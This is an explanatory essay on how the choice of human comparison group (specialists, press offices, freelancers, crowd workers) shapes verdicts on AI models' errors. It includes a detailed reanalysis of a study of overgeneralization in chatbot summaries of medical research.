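# Choosing the human baseline when judging the errors of AI models

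## What a human baseline is and what it can decide

A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same task that an AI model is judged on. If twelve nurses answer the same hundred questions about medication as a chatbot and get 81 right on average, the baseline is 81 percent. Researchers collect baselines for tasks such as image recognition, exam questions, diagnosis and forecasting. News reports that an AI model is "superhuman" or "worse than a person" are usually based on one of these baselines.

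An epistemic failure is an error in what a model asserts or in how sure it is. For example, a chatbot may make a false claim, such as giving the wrong year for a mayor's election. It may overgeneralize, which means that its summary makes a broader claim than the text does. If a drug helped sixty men over 65 in a trial, the chatbot may write that the drug helps patients. It may diagnose pneumonia when given the symptoms of a blood clot in the lung, or assign a probability of 90 percent to events that happen 60 percent of the time. It may also tell a man who left his friend's wedding over the seating plan that he did nothing wrong.

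People make all of these errors too, so anyone who counts a model's errors will soon ask how many a person would have made. This is hard to answer because people's scores vary.

### Two standards for an error

A tester can judge an answer by an absolute or a relative standard. The absolute standard is what determines whether the answer is correct, such as the source text for a summary, the patient's actual disease for a diagnosis, or what happened for a forecast. The relative standard is how people perform on the same task. A summary that presents one trial's result as a general law fails the absolute standard even if most journalists would have written the same sentence.

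Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, used both an absolute standard and a human baseline. They checked whether models' summaries of scientific texts made broader claims than the originals, for instance by turning a result about particular participants into a statement like "parental warmth is protective". They also compared the models' summaries of medical articles with expert-written summaries of the same articles. Their absolute standard was only faithfulness to the text. They did not assess whether the original articles had enough evidence for their own conclusions, and they cite earlier studies in which scientists also overgeneralized.

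Neither standard yields a number that can settle whether to use a model. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that reads knee X-rays for osteoarthritis at a Copenhagen hospital and misclassified its first patient. In an earlier validation, its error rate was similar to that of human readers: it erred on 13 percent of images, and they erred on 10 to 14 percent. Yet when the team polled the radiology department, the 44 staff members whose answers they analyzed would accept errors on 6.8 percent of images from an AI model and 11.3 percent from people. This was an informal phone poll in one department, and it tells us more about how much the staff trust AI than about how accurately it reads knee X-rays.

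The team's other questions are harder to dismiss. Is a slightly less accurate program worth having if it frees radiologists for more complicated scans? Is the same number of mistakes acceptable if they are different mistakes? A wrong reading of an arthritic knee is rarely dangerous, so a hospital can accept an error rate there that would be alarming in a program that rules out strokes. Even the absolute standard is uncertain in this case, since doctors still dispute how well the X-ray criteria match the clinical condition.

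### The choices behind every baseline

Anyone measuring a human baseline has to decide which people to test, which items to give them, what tools and how much time to allow, what pay or other incentive to offer, and who will judge the answers. Each choice can change the score.

The first choice in setting a human baseline is whom to test. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that AI researchers tend to use whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks through an online platform, usually without training in the subject). In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) would instead use a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits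 a test of general cognitive ability, but it would be an odd baseline for diagnosis, where most readers want to know how doctors do.

A human baseline can score people individually or as a group. A crowd aggregate is the median or mean of many people's answers, and it is usually more accurate than most of the individuals in it. Diagnoses have no mean, but researchers can pool them in a similar way. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) merged the ranked lists of doctors and medical students who had worked independently on the same teaching cases, giving more weight to the diagnoses each person had ranked higher. Individuals were right on 62.5 percent of cases and groups of nine on 85.6 percent. Individual specialists were right on 66.3 percent of cases in their own field, while groups of nine non-specialists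 were right on 85.5 percent of those cases. A model that scored 75 percent on such cases would be more accurate than the typical doctor or specialist, but less accurate than the pooled answers of nine non-specialists.

The tools and time people are given can also change how they compare with models. An open-book test lets people use search engines and reference works, which a closed-book test forbids. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, and people under several viewing conditions, on the same 960 questions about pictures. People who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question got 66.9 percent right, while those who read the question first and had no time limit got 81.0 percent. Thirteen of the models beat the first score, and six beat the second.

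Participants' motivation is easy to overlook because the score doesn't show it. ARC is a family of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. For one version, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that participants came to a supervised room and received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. *H-ARC* (2024) tested online workers on an earlier version. It states that their average shows how a paid internet worker typically does "at the given pay rate", and that tying pay to correct answers or using a broader sample might have changed the result.

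Item selection, meaning how the tester chose the texts, cases or questions, can change a headline figure, as the ARC puzzles show. When the developers tested candidate puzzles, people succeeded in 62 percent of their attempts. For the final set, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two to ten people tried each task and at least two of them solved it. "Humans can solve 100 percent" is therefore true of the final set, partly because of how the developers assembled it, but it does not mean that a typical person would score 100 percent.

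Last, the result depends on how the answers are scored. Barnett and colleagues counted a case as solved if the right diagnosis was among the top three. Their groups of nine would have scored 70.3 percent if only the first diagnosis on the merged list had counted, and 89.6 percent if the top five had. A fair comparison of diagnostic skill therefore has to allow the model and the doctor the same number of guesses.

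Published reports often leave these details out. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduced benchmarks (standard test sets) for questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human baseline, and only one of the other 49 stated a time limit. Romero and colleagues note that reviews of published baselines have found samples that were small or chosen for convenience, different test items for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, reports should state the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they had.

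### A worked example

Suppose a model, a group of specialists and a group of lay writers each summarize the same 200 medical texts, 150 easy and 50 hard, and a researcher counts the summaries that overgeneralize. In this invented example, the model overgeneralizes on 3 easy texts and 37 hard ones, or 20 percent of the total. Specialists overgeneralize on 6 easy and 4 hard texts, or 5 percent, and lay writers on 45 easy and 25 hard texts, or 35 percent.

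One newspaper reports that AI overgeneralizes four times as often as humans, while another reports that it makes just over half as many such errors as humans. Both calculations are correct, but the newspapers use "humans" to mean different groups of people.

In the next example, every writer stays as good as before and only the mix of texts changes. The model's error rate is 2 percent on easy texts and 74 percent on hard ones. The rates are 4 and 8 percent for specialists, and 30 and 50 percent for lay writers. Each overall rate is the average of the easy and hard rates, weighted by the share of each kind of text.

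| Share of hard texts | Model | Specialists | Lay writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% | 30% |
| 25% (the original set) | 20% | 5% | 35% |
| 50% | 38% | 6% | 40% |
| 75% | 56% | 7% | 45% |

The model does better than both the lay writers and the specialists when all the texts are easy, and worse than both when three in four are hard. It falls behind the lay writers once hard texts make up more than about 54 percent of the set, and it beats the specialists only if fewer than about 3 percent are hard. A researcher who picks difficult texts because they are more interesting, or short ones because they take less work to score, can unintentionally determine the ranking.

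*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) compared GoogLeNet, that year's winning image recognition network, with two people who sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. The first person had practiced on 500 images and erred on 5.1 percent of the test images, against 6.8 percent for the network. The second had practiced on 100 and erred on 12.0 percent of a smaller sample, against 5.8 percent for the network. Nearly half of the second person's errors came from overlooking the right category in the list. The network therefore did worse than one person and better than the other, and the difference between the two people seems to come mostly from practice, as far as a sample of two can show.

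The result also depended on the mix of pictures in the test, because the first annotator and the network tended to fail on different kinds. Fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, accounted for 37 percent of the annotator's errors and only 7 percent of the network's. Very small or thin objects, such as sunglasses and quill pens, accounted for about a fifth of the network's errors and none of the annotator's.

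### Which question the baseline serves

There is no correct baseline in general, because people ask for one with different purposes in mind.

One purpose of a human baseline is to help decide whether a model should replace the person now doing a job. The model should then be compared with that person, working with the usual tools, time pressure and mix of cases. *The Best Available Human Standard*, an October 2023 essay by Ethan Mollick on One Useful Thing, compares the model with whoever could actually help in that situation. For a patient with a rash at three in the morning, that may be no one. A world-class dermatologist in another city would raise the baseline but is irrelevant to her choice.

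Even if a model outperforms the current worker in a fair comparison, that does not show it should replace the worker. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, point out that testing a model on its own does not measure how much better a person does with its help. For example, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, found that four of five models from 2023 and 2024 outscored the average physician on 2,133 written cases. But when a model failed to list the right diagnosis, an individual physician still named it 30 to 38 percent of the time, depending on the model, and combining physicians' and models' diagnoses raised accuracy. Burnell and colleagues likewise want a system tested separately in the actual workflow before anyone deploys it, whatever its score against a human sample.

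A second purpose is to find out whether a model has reached the best human level. This requires a comparison with experts who have good tools, enough time and a reason to try, and perhaps with a crowd aggregate as well. Even then, "best" needs a definition. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, counts the actions that people need and keeps three reference points. The lowest count is an estimate for someone who already understands the puzzle. The next combines the best first attempts at each level, even if different people made them. The official baseline is a first attempt somewhat better than the middle of the group. A model could pass this baseline and still be well short of the other two.

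The remaining purpose is to learn whether a model lacks an ability that people have. Average scores are of limited use for this, because a puzzle that most online workers fail out of boredom is still within human reach. A set in which at least two people solved every puzzle is a sensible test for this purpose, though it would be a poor one for deciding whom to hire.

### Performance and competence

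The question about abilities depends on a distinction from linguistics between competence and performance. Chaz Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) defines competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does when prompted to show that knowledge. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies are clumsy and drop their toys as if they didn't understand gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall.

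The distinction between competence and performance can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to talk, but that might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim sign language. He picked up some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which made the case for a real gap in competence much stronger.

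Firestone wants testers to take the same care with machines. They can give a machine human limits, give people a machine's limits, or fit the task to each. In one experiment, people saw meaningless patterns that an image network had labeled as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. When people had to choose from the network's labels, they picked the same label as the network more often than chance would predict. The network behaved oddly partly because it had no way to answer "none of these". Other failures remained under this kind of scrutiny. In one task, people needed six examples to learn to judge whether two shapes were the same, while the best network of that type and period did no better than chance after a million.

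Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a study in which people beat language models at matching subjects to verbs in deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had not. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers readily doubt whether a model's successes show real competence, but much more rarely ask whether its failures have a cause other than a lack of competence.

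That complaint is fair when the subject is what models can do, but it carries less weight when the subject is the errors that reach a reader. If a model leaves the limits of a study out of a two-sentence summary, the summary can mislead its reader even if the model lists those limits correctly when asked. A decision about replacement therefore depends on how both the model and the human perform under working conditions. Firestone borrows the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of inflating human intelligence in such comparisons, as when a machine in poor conditions has to compete with a skilled person in ideal ones. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, for example by comparing a model that has a carefully tuned prompt with a bored crowd worker who is paid by the item.

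## Summaries of medical research compared with summaries by specialist doctors

In 2025 several news outlets reported that chatbots were five times more likely than human experts to overgeneralize scientific findings. The figure comes from a study by Peters and Chin-Yee, whose experts were specialists writing for other doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest from the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models did make broad claims more often than these specialists, but the outlets misread the statistic when they reported it as "five times more likely", and the size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of texts and writers.

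### How the summaries were scored

Peters and Chin-Yee tested ten models. They chose GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2 in January 2024, when these were among the most widely used. In March 2025 they added ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. The models wrote 4,900 summaries, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full-length articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from four leading medical journals, including the *Lancet*, and half from four journals that cover many sciences, including *Nature*. The 100 full-length articles were all clinical studies from the medical journals, and each had a Journal Watch summary.

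The researchers looked for three kinds of broad claim, including generic claims, which describe a whole category without a quantity such as "many" or "75 percent". One abstract reported that patients who took aspirin after a hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis had more blood clots within 90 days than patients who took enoxaparin, another anti-clotting drug. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" after such operations, and left out the 90-day period and the osteoarthritis.

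A result in the present tense also counted as broad, because it seems to apply to everyone, whereas the past tense limits it to the people in one study. When an abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats of a certain kind, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The remaining kind of broad claim was a recommendation. One abstract described its results as supporting a Mediterranean diet for people who already had heart disease, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered" for such patients.

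Two researchers labeled the conclusions of each text "generalized" if they found at least one claim of these kinds, and "restricted" if they found none. Peters and Chin-Yee report that a third researcher, who did not know where the summaries came from, applied the same criteria to 100 texts. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labels are therefore reliable, but they are coarse, since a summary with one verb in the present tense gets the same label as a summary that recommends a drug to everyone.

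### Results against the original texts

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had generalized conclusions. When the prompt simply asked for a summary, 89 of LLaMA 3.3's summaries had them, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's, 46 of DeepSeek's and 19 of Claude 2's. Over the whole study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet's count of 40 was twice that of the originals.

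Errors in the opposite direction were rare in the newer models. ChatGPT-4o, for example, broadened 48 of the medical abstracts and narrowed 3.

When the prompt told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, most of them made more broad claims. DeepSeek's score rose from 46 to 87 and ChatGPT-4o's from 65 to 80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who are told not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. Since the wording of a prompt can change a model's score by 41 points, it is as much a part of the comparison as the choice of people.

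### What an odds ratio of 4.85 means

To compare the models with specialists, Peters and Chin-Yee used the 600 summaries of full-length articles: 100 from GPT-4 Turbo, 100 from each of three runs of ChatGPT-4 (the same model, used through its website), 100 from ChatGPT-4o and 100 from DeepSeek. Overall, the models' summaries had generalized conclusions more often than the Journal Watch summaries of the same articles (odds ratio 4.85, 95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

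Odds are the number of cases in which something happens divided by the number in which it does not. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had generalized conclusions and 80 did not, so the odds were 20/80, or 0.25. For LLaMA 3.3's summaries of them, the odds were 89/11, or about 8.1. The odds ratio is the second figure divided by the first, or about 32, although generalized conclusions were only about four and a half times as common in the summaries as in the abstracts. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the probabilities when an event is rare, but much larger when it is common.

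Converting 4.85 into a ratio of probabilities requires knowing how often the specialists made broad claims. If 1 percent of their summaries contained one, the models' share would be 4.7 percent, and "nearly five times" would be right. If the specialists' share was 10 percent, the models' would be 35 percent, or 3.5 times as much. If the specialists' share was 50 percent, the models' would be 83 percent, or 1.7 times as much.

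The study's regression table suggests a share of roughly half. The uncertainty of an odds ratio depends on how common the event is. With two groups of 100 texts, the standard error of the log odds ratio is smallest, at 0.28, when the event occurs in half of each group. Peters and Chin-Yee report 0.29 for Journal Watch against the original articles, which would fit a share between 40 and 60 percent. This is only a rough guide, because their analysis also allowed for differences between articles.

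An earlier review by two of the same researchers and a colleague makes this plausible. In *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* (2024), Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee found that 52.5 percent of clinical articles extended their results beyond the national population sampled. They also compared 100 articles with their Journal Watch summaries and found no significant difference in how many contained generalized claims.

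The odds ratios in the next table come from the study. The other two columns are based on the assumption that exactly half of the Journal Watch summaries contained a broad claim.

| Source of summaries | Odds ratio against Journal Watch | Estimated share with a broad claim | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.1 | 67% | 1.3 |
| ChatGPT-4, three runs | 3.2 to 6.5 | 76% to 87% | 1.5 to 1.7 |
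| ChatGPT-4o | 17 | 94% | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 97% | 1.9 |
| All six batches | 4.85 | 83% | 1.7 |

If the specialists' share was between 40 and 60 percent, the models together were 1.5 to 1.9 times as likely as the specialists to make a broad claim. No model could have been five times as likely, because five times 40 percent is more than 100 percent. The difference is still large, since on this estimate nearly every DeepSeek summary contained a broad claim, compared with about half of the specialists' summaries. The combined figure also depends on the mix of models, since half of the 600 summaries came from ChatGPT-4.

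News reports introduced further errors. Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings* applies the comparison with experts to all 4,900 summaries, although only 600 had a human counterpart. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* lists Llama among the models that did worse than the experts, but Peters and Chin-Yee never compared a LLaMA model with them. Both reports also treat the figure as a rate of overgeneralizing or oversimplifying, but the comparison with Journal Watch counted every broad claim, including those already in the research article being summarized.

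The specialists' summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles, but this result is uncertain. The odds ratio was 1.35, and its standard error gives an interval from about 0.8 to 2.4. The data are compatible with specialists being slightly more careful than the articles or broadening the claims of a fair number of them.

### How the choice of texts shaped the result

The choice of abstracts also had a large effect. Peters and Chin-Yee give counts for all 200 abstracts and for the 100 medical ones, so subtraction gives the counts for the general science journals. The table shows results for the older models with the simple prompt, with changes from the original abstracts in parentheses.

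| Texts with generalized conclusions | All 200 | 100 medical | 100 general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 108 | 20 | 88 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 122 (+14) | 34 (+14) | 88 (0) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 141 (+33) | 50 (+30) | 91 (+3) |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 134 (+26) | 51 (+31) | 83 (−5) |
| Claude 2 | 105 (−3) | 19 (−1) | 86 (−2) |

Nearly all of the net increase is in the medical texts. If the researchers had used only the general science journals, they would have found that these four models made broad claims about as often as the scientists did. With only the medical journals, they would have found two and a half times as many generalized texts from GPT-4 Turbo as among the originals.

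The models had less room to add generalizations in general science than in medicine, so their smaller net increases there don't show that they are more careful with physics or psychology. Of the 100 general science abstracts, 88 already counted as generalized, so a model could add at most 12. GPT-4 Turbo's net increase was 3 out of a possible 12 in general science and 30 out of a possible 80 in medicine. With the prompt that asked for accuracy, the increases were 7 and 36, so relative to the room available, the general science result was worse. The models also had far more general science abstracts to narrow, and any narrowing would lower the net increase.

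The score can also stay the same when an already broad claim becomes broader. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo added a generic claim when summarizing 51 abstracts that had none, but only 41 abstracts moved from restricted to generalized. At least ten of the 51 must therefore have already contained another kind of broad claim, so their overall label didn't change.

Verb tense probably explains much of the gap between 20 and 88. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the older models' results by kind of claim for eight combinations of model and prompt. In all eight, the number of abstracts that moved from restricted to generalized equals the number in which the model changed the past tense to the present. Generic claims are in the present tense by definition, and recommendations usually are too, so the overall score seems to depend on whether a text states any result in the present tense. Leading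 medical journals commonly prefer the past tense for results, as the researchers note, so their abstracts are scored as generalized much less often.

This also bears on the widely reported finding that newer models did worse than older ones. The researchers tested the newer models only on medical abstracts, where the room for error was greatest. GPT-4 Turbo's net increase was 16.5 percent of the 200 abstracts but 30 percent of the medical ones, slightly above DeepSeek's 26 percent with the same simple prompt. On the medical texts with that prompt, the trend is mixed. The count rose from 51 to 89 between the two LLaMA models and from 19 to 31 to 40 across the three Claude models. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 34 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 50 for GPT-4 Turbo and 65 for ChatGPT-4o, then fell to 41 for ChatGPT-4.5.

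The choice of denominator can also make a model look better than it was. LLaMA 3.3 broadened 73 of the 100 medical abstracts when asked for accuracy, but 20 of the 100 were already generalized, so they could not be counted as errors. It broadened 91 percent of the other 80.

### The dispute over the comparison group

Peters and Chin-Yee note that their result differs from that of a 2024 study by Van Veen and colleagues, in which the best models' clinical summaries were more complete and correct than human ones. They also concede that Journal Watch is a narrow sample of human writing. Its contributors are experts writing for experts, while a university media office or a marketing department has more reason to promote a finding and may broaden claims more often. The human writers also knew their audience, whereas the prompts did not ask the models to write as a specialist or for specialists.

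In the newsletter essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects to using either the abstracts or the digest as a standard. He argues that abstracts in elite medical journals are deliberately brief and cautious, and that digests for clinicians are also restrained, so a summary that tries to explain what a finding means will almost inevitably count as an error. Researchers go much further in interpreting their findings in the discussion sections of their own papers, where readers expect it. Grawitch thinks a summary belongs between an abstract and a discussion. He accepts that many models depart from the source's wording, but he thinks the study cannot be used to distinguish exaggerations from reasonable inferences, or to show that the models do anything worse than scientists do.

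Grawitch's point fits the medical abstracts well but fits the general science abstracts poorly. The study scored 88 of those 100 abstracts as not restrained at all. The models' summaries of full-length articles also contained broad claims more often than the articles did (odds ratio 6.72), even though full-length articles include the discussion section that Grawitch has in mind.

Peters and Chin-Yee argue that a summary should be faithful to its source because someone who asks only for a summary wants to know what the text claims. They grant that the evidence can justify a broad claim and that a broad claim is sometimes the clearest way to inform the public. But the original researchers may have kept a claim narrow because their evidence did not support a broader one, and a reader of the summary may not be able to tell whether the researchers or the summarizer broadened it.

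In one of the researchers' examples, a trial found that dulaglutide, at one of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The trial conclusion that the researchers quote does not mention safety, so a summary should not add that claim, even if it explains more than an abstract does.

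Such a sentence is an error whoever writes it, but the right comparison group depends on what the reader would otherwise use. Specialists are the right baseline for a doctor deciding whether to replace a Journal Watch subscription with a chatbot. Someone who would otherwise read about the trial in a newspaper needs to know how faithfully the chatbot summarizes it compared with newspapers.

### How often people exaggerate

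University press offices are an obvious alternative baseline, because much health news starts with them. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, examined 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities in 2011, along with the journal articles behind them and 668 news stories. Like Peters and Chin-Yee, they took the journal article as the standard and counted claims that went beyond it.

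In the study, 40 percent of the press releases gave more direct or explicit advice than the article. Among those about correlational research, 33 percent made a stronger causal claim, and among those about studies of animals, cells or simulations, 36 percent drew a stronger conclusion about humans. Each percentage covers only the press releases relevant to that question. The figure for advice, for example, excludes cases in which the article, the press release and the news all gave none.

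Much of the exaggeration in the news was already in the press release. When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81 percent of the resulting news stories did too, compared with 18 percent when it did not. Sumner and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove journalists copied the error, since something in the journal article could have misled both them and the press release writers.

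These percentages can't be compared directly with the models' scores because the two teams counted different things. Their counts are most comparable for advice. In the breakdown for the older models, Peters and Chin-Yee found new recommendations in 0.5 to 5 percent of summaries. In the press release study, 85 of 462 releases, or 18 percent, strengthened the advice. Part of the gap comes from the British team's broader definition, which also included hints and changes in directness. Even so, the older models might have looked restrained in giving advice if they had been compared with a press office.

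The causal scale that Sumner and colleagues used would also catch errors that seem minor when judged only by tense. One abstract in the chatbot study reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, like the sentence about coffee, but the model also turned a correlation into a cause, which is a much more serious mistake.

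The accuracy of press releases also changes over time. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with releases from 2014 and 2015. The exaggeration rates were 51 percent for advice, 27 percent for causal claims and 21 percent for conclusions about humans. They link the drop in exaggerated conclusions about humans to an agreement in which British institutions promised to be more open about animal research. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that causal overstatement fell from 28 percent in 2014 to 13 percent in 2015, after the first study had drawn wide publicity. The change may be natural fluctuation, but a model that overstated 20 percent of causal claims would have done better than press offices in 2014 and worse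 than them in 2015.

Bratton and colleagues also came to doubt their own measure of advice. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a responsible press officer may add a warning not to eat too much. Their rules counted that warning as an exaggeration whenever the article lacked it. Writing for a different audience can justify wording advice differently, a point close to Grawitch's complaint about summaries.

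There is still some reason to use journal articles as the standard. Sumner and colleagues grant that some are too cautious, but they assume that pressure to publish leads most authors to claim at least as much as their evidence allows. If so, a press release or chatbot summary that makes stronger claims than the article is probably exaggerating. In support of this assumption, 52.5 percent of clinical articles generalized beyond the population they had sampled. This also means that even a faithful summary can repeat an exaggeration.

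### How readers interpret broad claims

Whether a broad sentence misleads depends partly on the reader. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees to rate 18 research conclusions from psychology and biomedicine. Each conclusion appeared as a generic claim, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants used five-point scales to rate how widely it applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to use it. The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each.

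Across all groups, participants rated past-tense conclusions 0.36 points lower than generic ones for how widely they applied. This supports the idea that tense matters, but the effect is modest for a feature that seems to decide the overall score in the chatbot study. Laypeople still took past-tense conclusions to apply much more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. Rewriting every summary in the past tense, which Peters and Chin-Yee recommend to developers, may therefore give lay readers only limited protection.

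Expertise made a difference of similar size. Averaged over the three wordings, biomedical researchers rated how widely the conclusions applied 0.48 points lower than laypeople did, and psychologists rated it 0.32 points lower. People with advanced degrees in other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople on generic claims. ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points higher than laypeople's, and DeepSeek-V3.1's were 0.53 points higher.

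A specialist who writes "statins reduce cardiovascular events" can expect other specialists to discount the claim, but a patient who reads it probably won't. So even if a chatbot's summaries matched Journal Watch's exactly, they could mislead lay readers more than Journal Watch misleads doctors.

Peters and colleagues also asked people and models which wording best reports a significant result of medium size. Among the human participants, 64 percent chose "this study suggests" and 6 percent chose the plain generic claim. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic claim 52 percent of the time, often giving as its reason that the claim was clear and confident, while DeepSeek-V3.1 chose "this study suggests" 56 percent of the time. ChatGPT-5's answers fit the tendency to write broad summaries, but a model's survey answers may not match what it writes when summarizing an article.

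### Press officers and newer models

In December 2023, the press office team at *Science* that summarizes forthcoming papers for journalists began to test whether ChatGPT Plus could follow its style. CASW's *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?* reports that the team concluded ChatGPT Plus did not meet their standards. Abigail Eisenstadt, who worked on the test, told the podcast Grammar Girl that it covered around 64 papers over a year, and that the team had to keep in mind its own bias as writers. The test does not provide a human baseline for overgeneralization, which would require someone to score the team's own summaries against the papers in the same way as the model's.

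There is even less evidence on how newer models summarize. Grawitch used the study's three prompts to ask ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to summarize Peters and Chin-Yee's paper. The summaries did not reliably contain the kinds of broad claim that the paper describes. He calls this anecdotal, and the test covered only one paper. But the newest models in the original study date from early 2025, and their scores varied so much with the model and the prompt that they are a poor guide to how a current chatbot would summarize the same abstracts.

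## News and clinical summaries: dataset references, hired writers and working staff

Peters and Chin-Yee could compare chatbots with *Journal Watch* because specialists had already written its digests for doctors. For a long time, researchers who studied news summaries had no reference as suitable, so they treated whatever short text a news site had printed with each article as the correct summary.

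### Reference summaries taken from news sites

A reference summary is the human-written summary that a dataset supplies as the standard for each text. The two most popular news datasets contain hundreds of thousands of them. CNN/DailyMail uses the bullet-point highlights that accompany articles on the CNN and Daily Mail sites, and XSum uses the bold sentence or sentences at the top of a BBC article (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*).

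The dataset references were written for other purposes. The highlights of one Daily Mail article about a £140,000 Hermès handbag begin with a "rare tote" and mention Hermès only in the last line. That order works under a headline but is confusing when the highlights are read as a paragraph. In XSum, the bold sentence is removed from each BBC article, and the model has to reproduce it from the rest. A name or number that appears only in that sentence therefore has no support in the text the model receives.

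Zhang and colleagues paid crowd workers to rate summaries of 100 articles from each dataset. Three people rated each summary for faithfulness to the article (yes or no) and for coherence and relevance (from 1 to 5). The summaries included the references and the output of ten language models and two older systems trained on the datasets. Most of the automatic systems scored better than the references. The BBC sentences did worst, scoring 0.37 out of 1 for faithfulness. The missing first sentence probably explains much of this, so the low score does not mean that the BBC's journalists got their facts wrong.

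Poor references also distort automatic scoring. ROUGE-L, a common measure, scores a summary by the sequences of words it shares with the reference. On the BBC articles, systems with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to be slightly less faithful (a rank correlation of −0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is perfect reversal). Adding five of the BBC references to the prompt as examples also lowered the faithfulness of Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, from 0.97 to 0.77.

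### Freelance writers as a new baseline

To get a better baseline, Zhang and colleagues hired six freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, after a trial round of five articles. The freelancers had written blog posts, product descriptions or introductions to web pages. They summarized 50 articles from each dataset in about 50 words apiece, as if for a newsletter about current events, and earned $4 per article for work that the researchers estimated at 12 to 15 minutes.

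Crowd workers then rated 100 of the new summaries the same way as before. The model in this table is Instruct Davinci, prompted without examples.

| Summaries | Faithfulness (0 to 1) | Coherence (1 to 5) | Relevance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail highlights | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 |
| Model, CNN and Daily Mail | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| BBC opening sentences | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| Model, BBC | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
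| Freelancers, both datasets | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Model, both datasets | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |

Anyone who took the references as the human baseline would conclude that the model summarized news far better than people do. Its summaries scored 60 points higher on faithfulness than the BBC sentences and 15 points higher than the highlights. They scored only 5 points higher than the freelancers' summaries, which were slightly more coherent than the model's.

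The last two rows are still not directly comparable, because the model's scores come from earlier prompts that asked for one sentence or three, while the freelancers wrote about 50 words. The researchers ran a second test with summaries of equal length. Instruct Davinci kept exceeding its word limit, so they asked it for 25 words to get about 50. Five new raters and one of the freelance writers then compared 100 pairs without knowing which summary came from the model. Overall, the raters liked the two equally, and they judged the freelancer's summary more informative 51.1 percent of the time.

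The tie between the model and the freelancers might not have held with six other raters. Agreement between the raters about which summary was better was only 0.07, barely above chance. Each rater leaned fairly consistently toward either the model or the freelancers, and these preferences canceled out.

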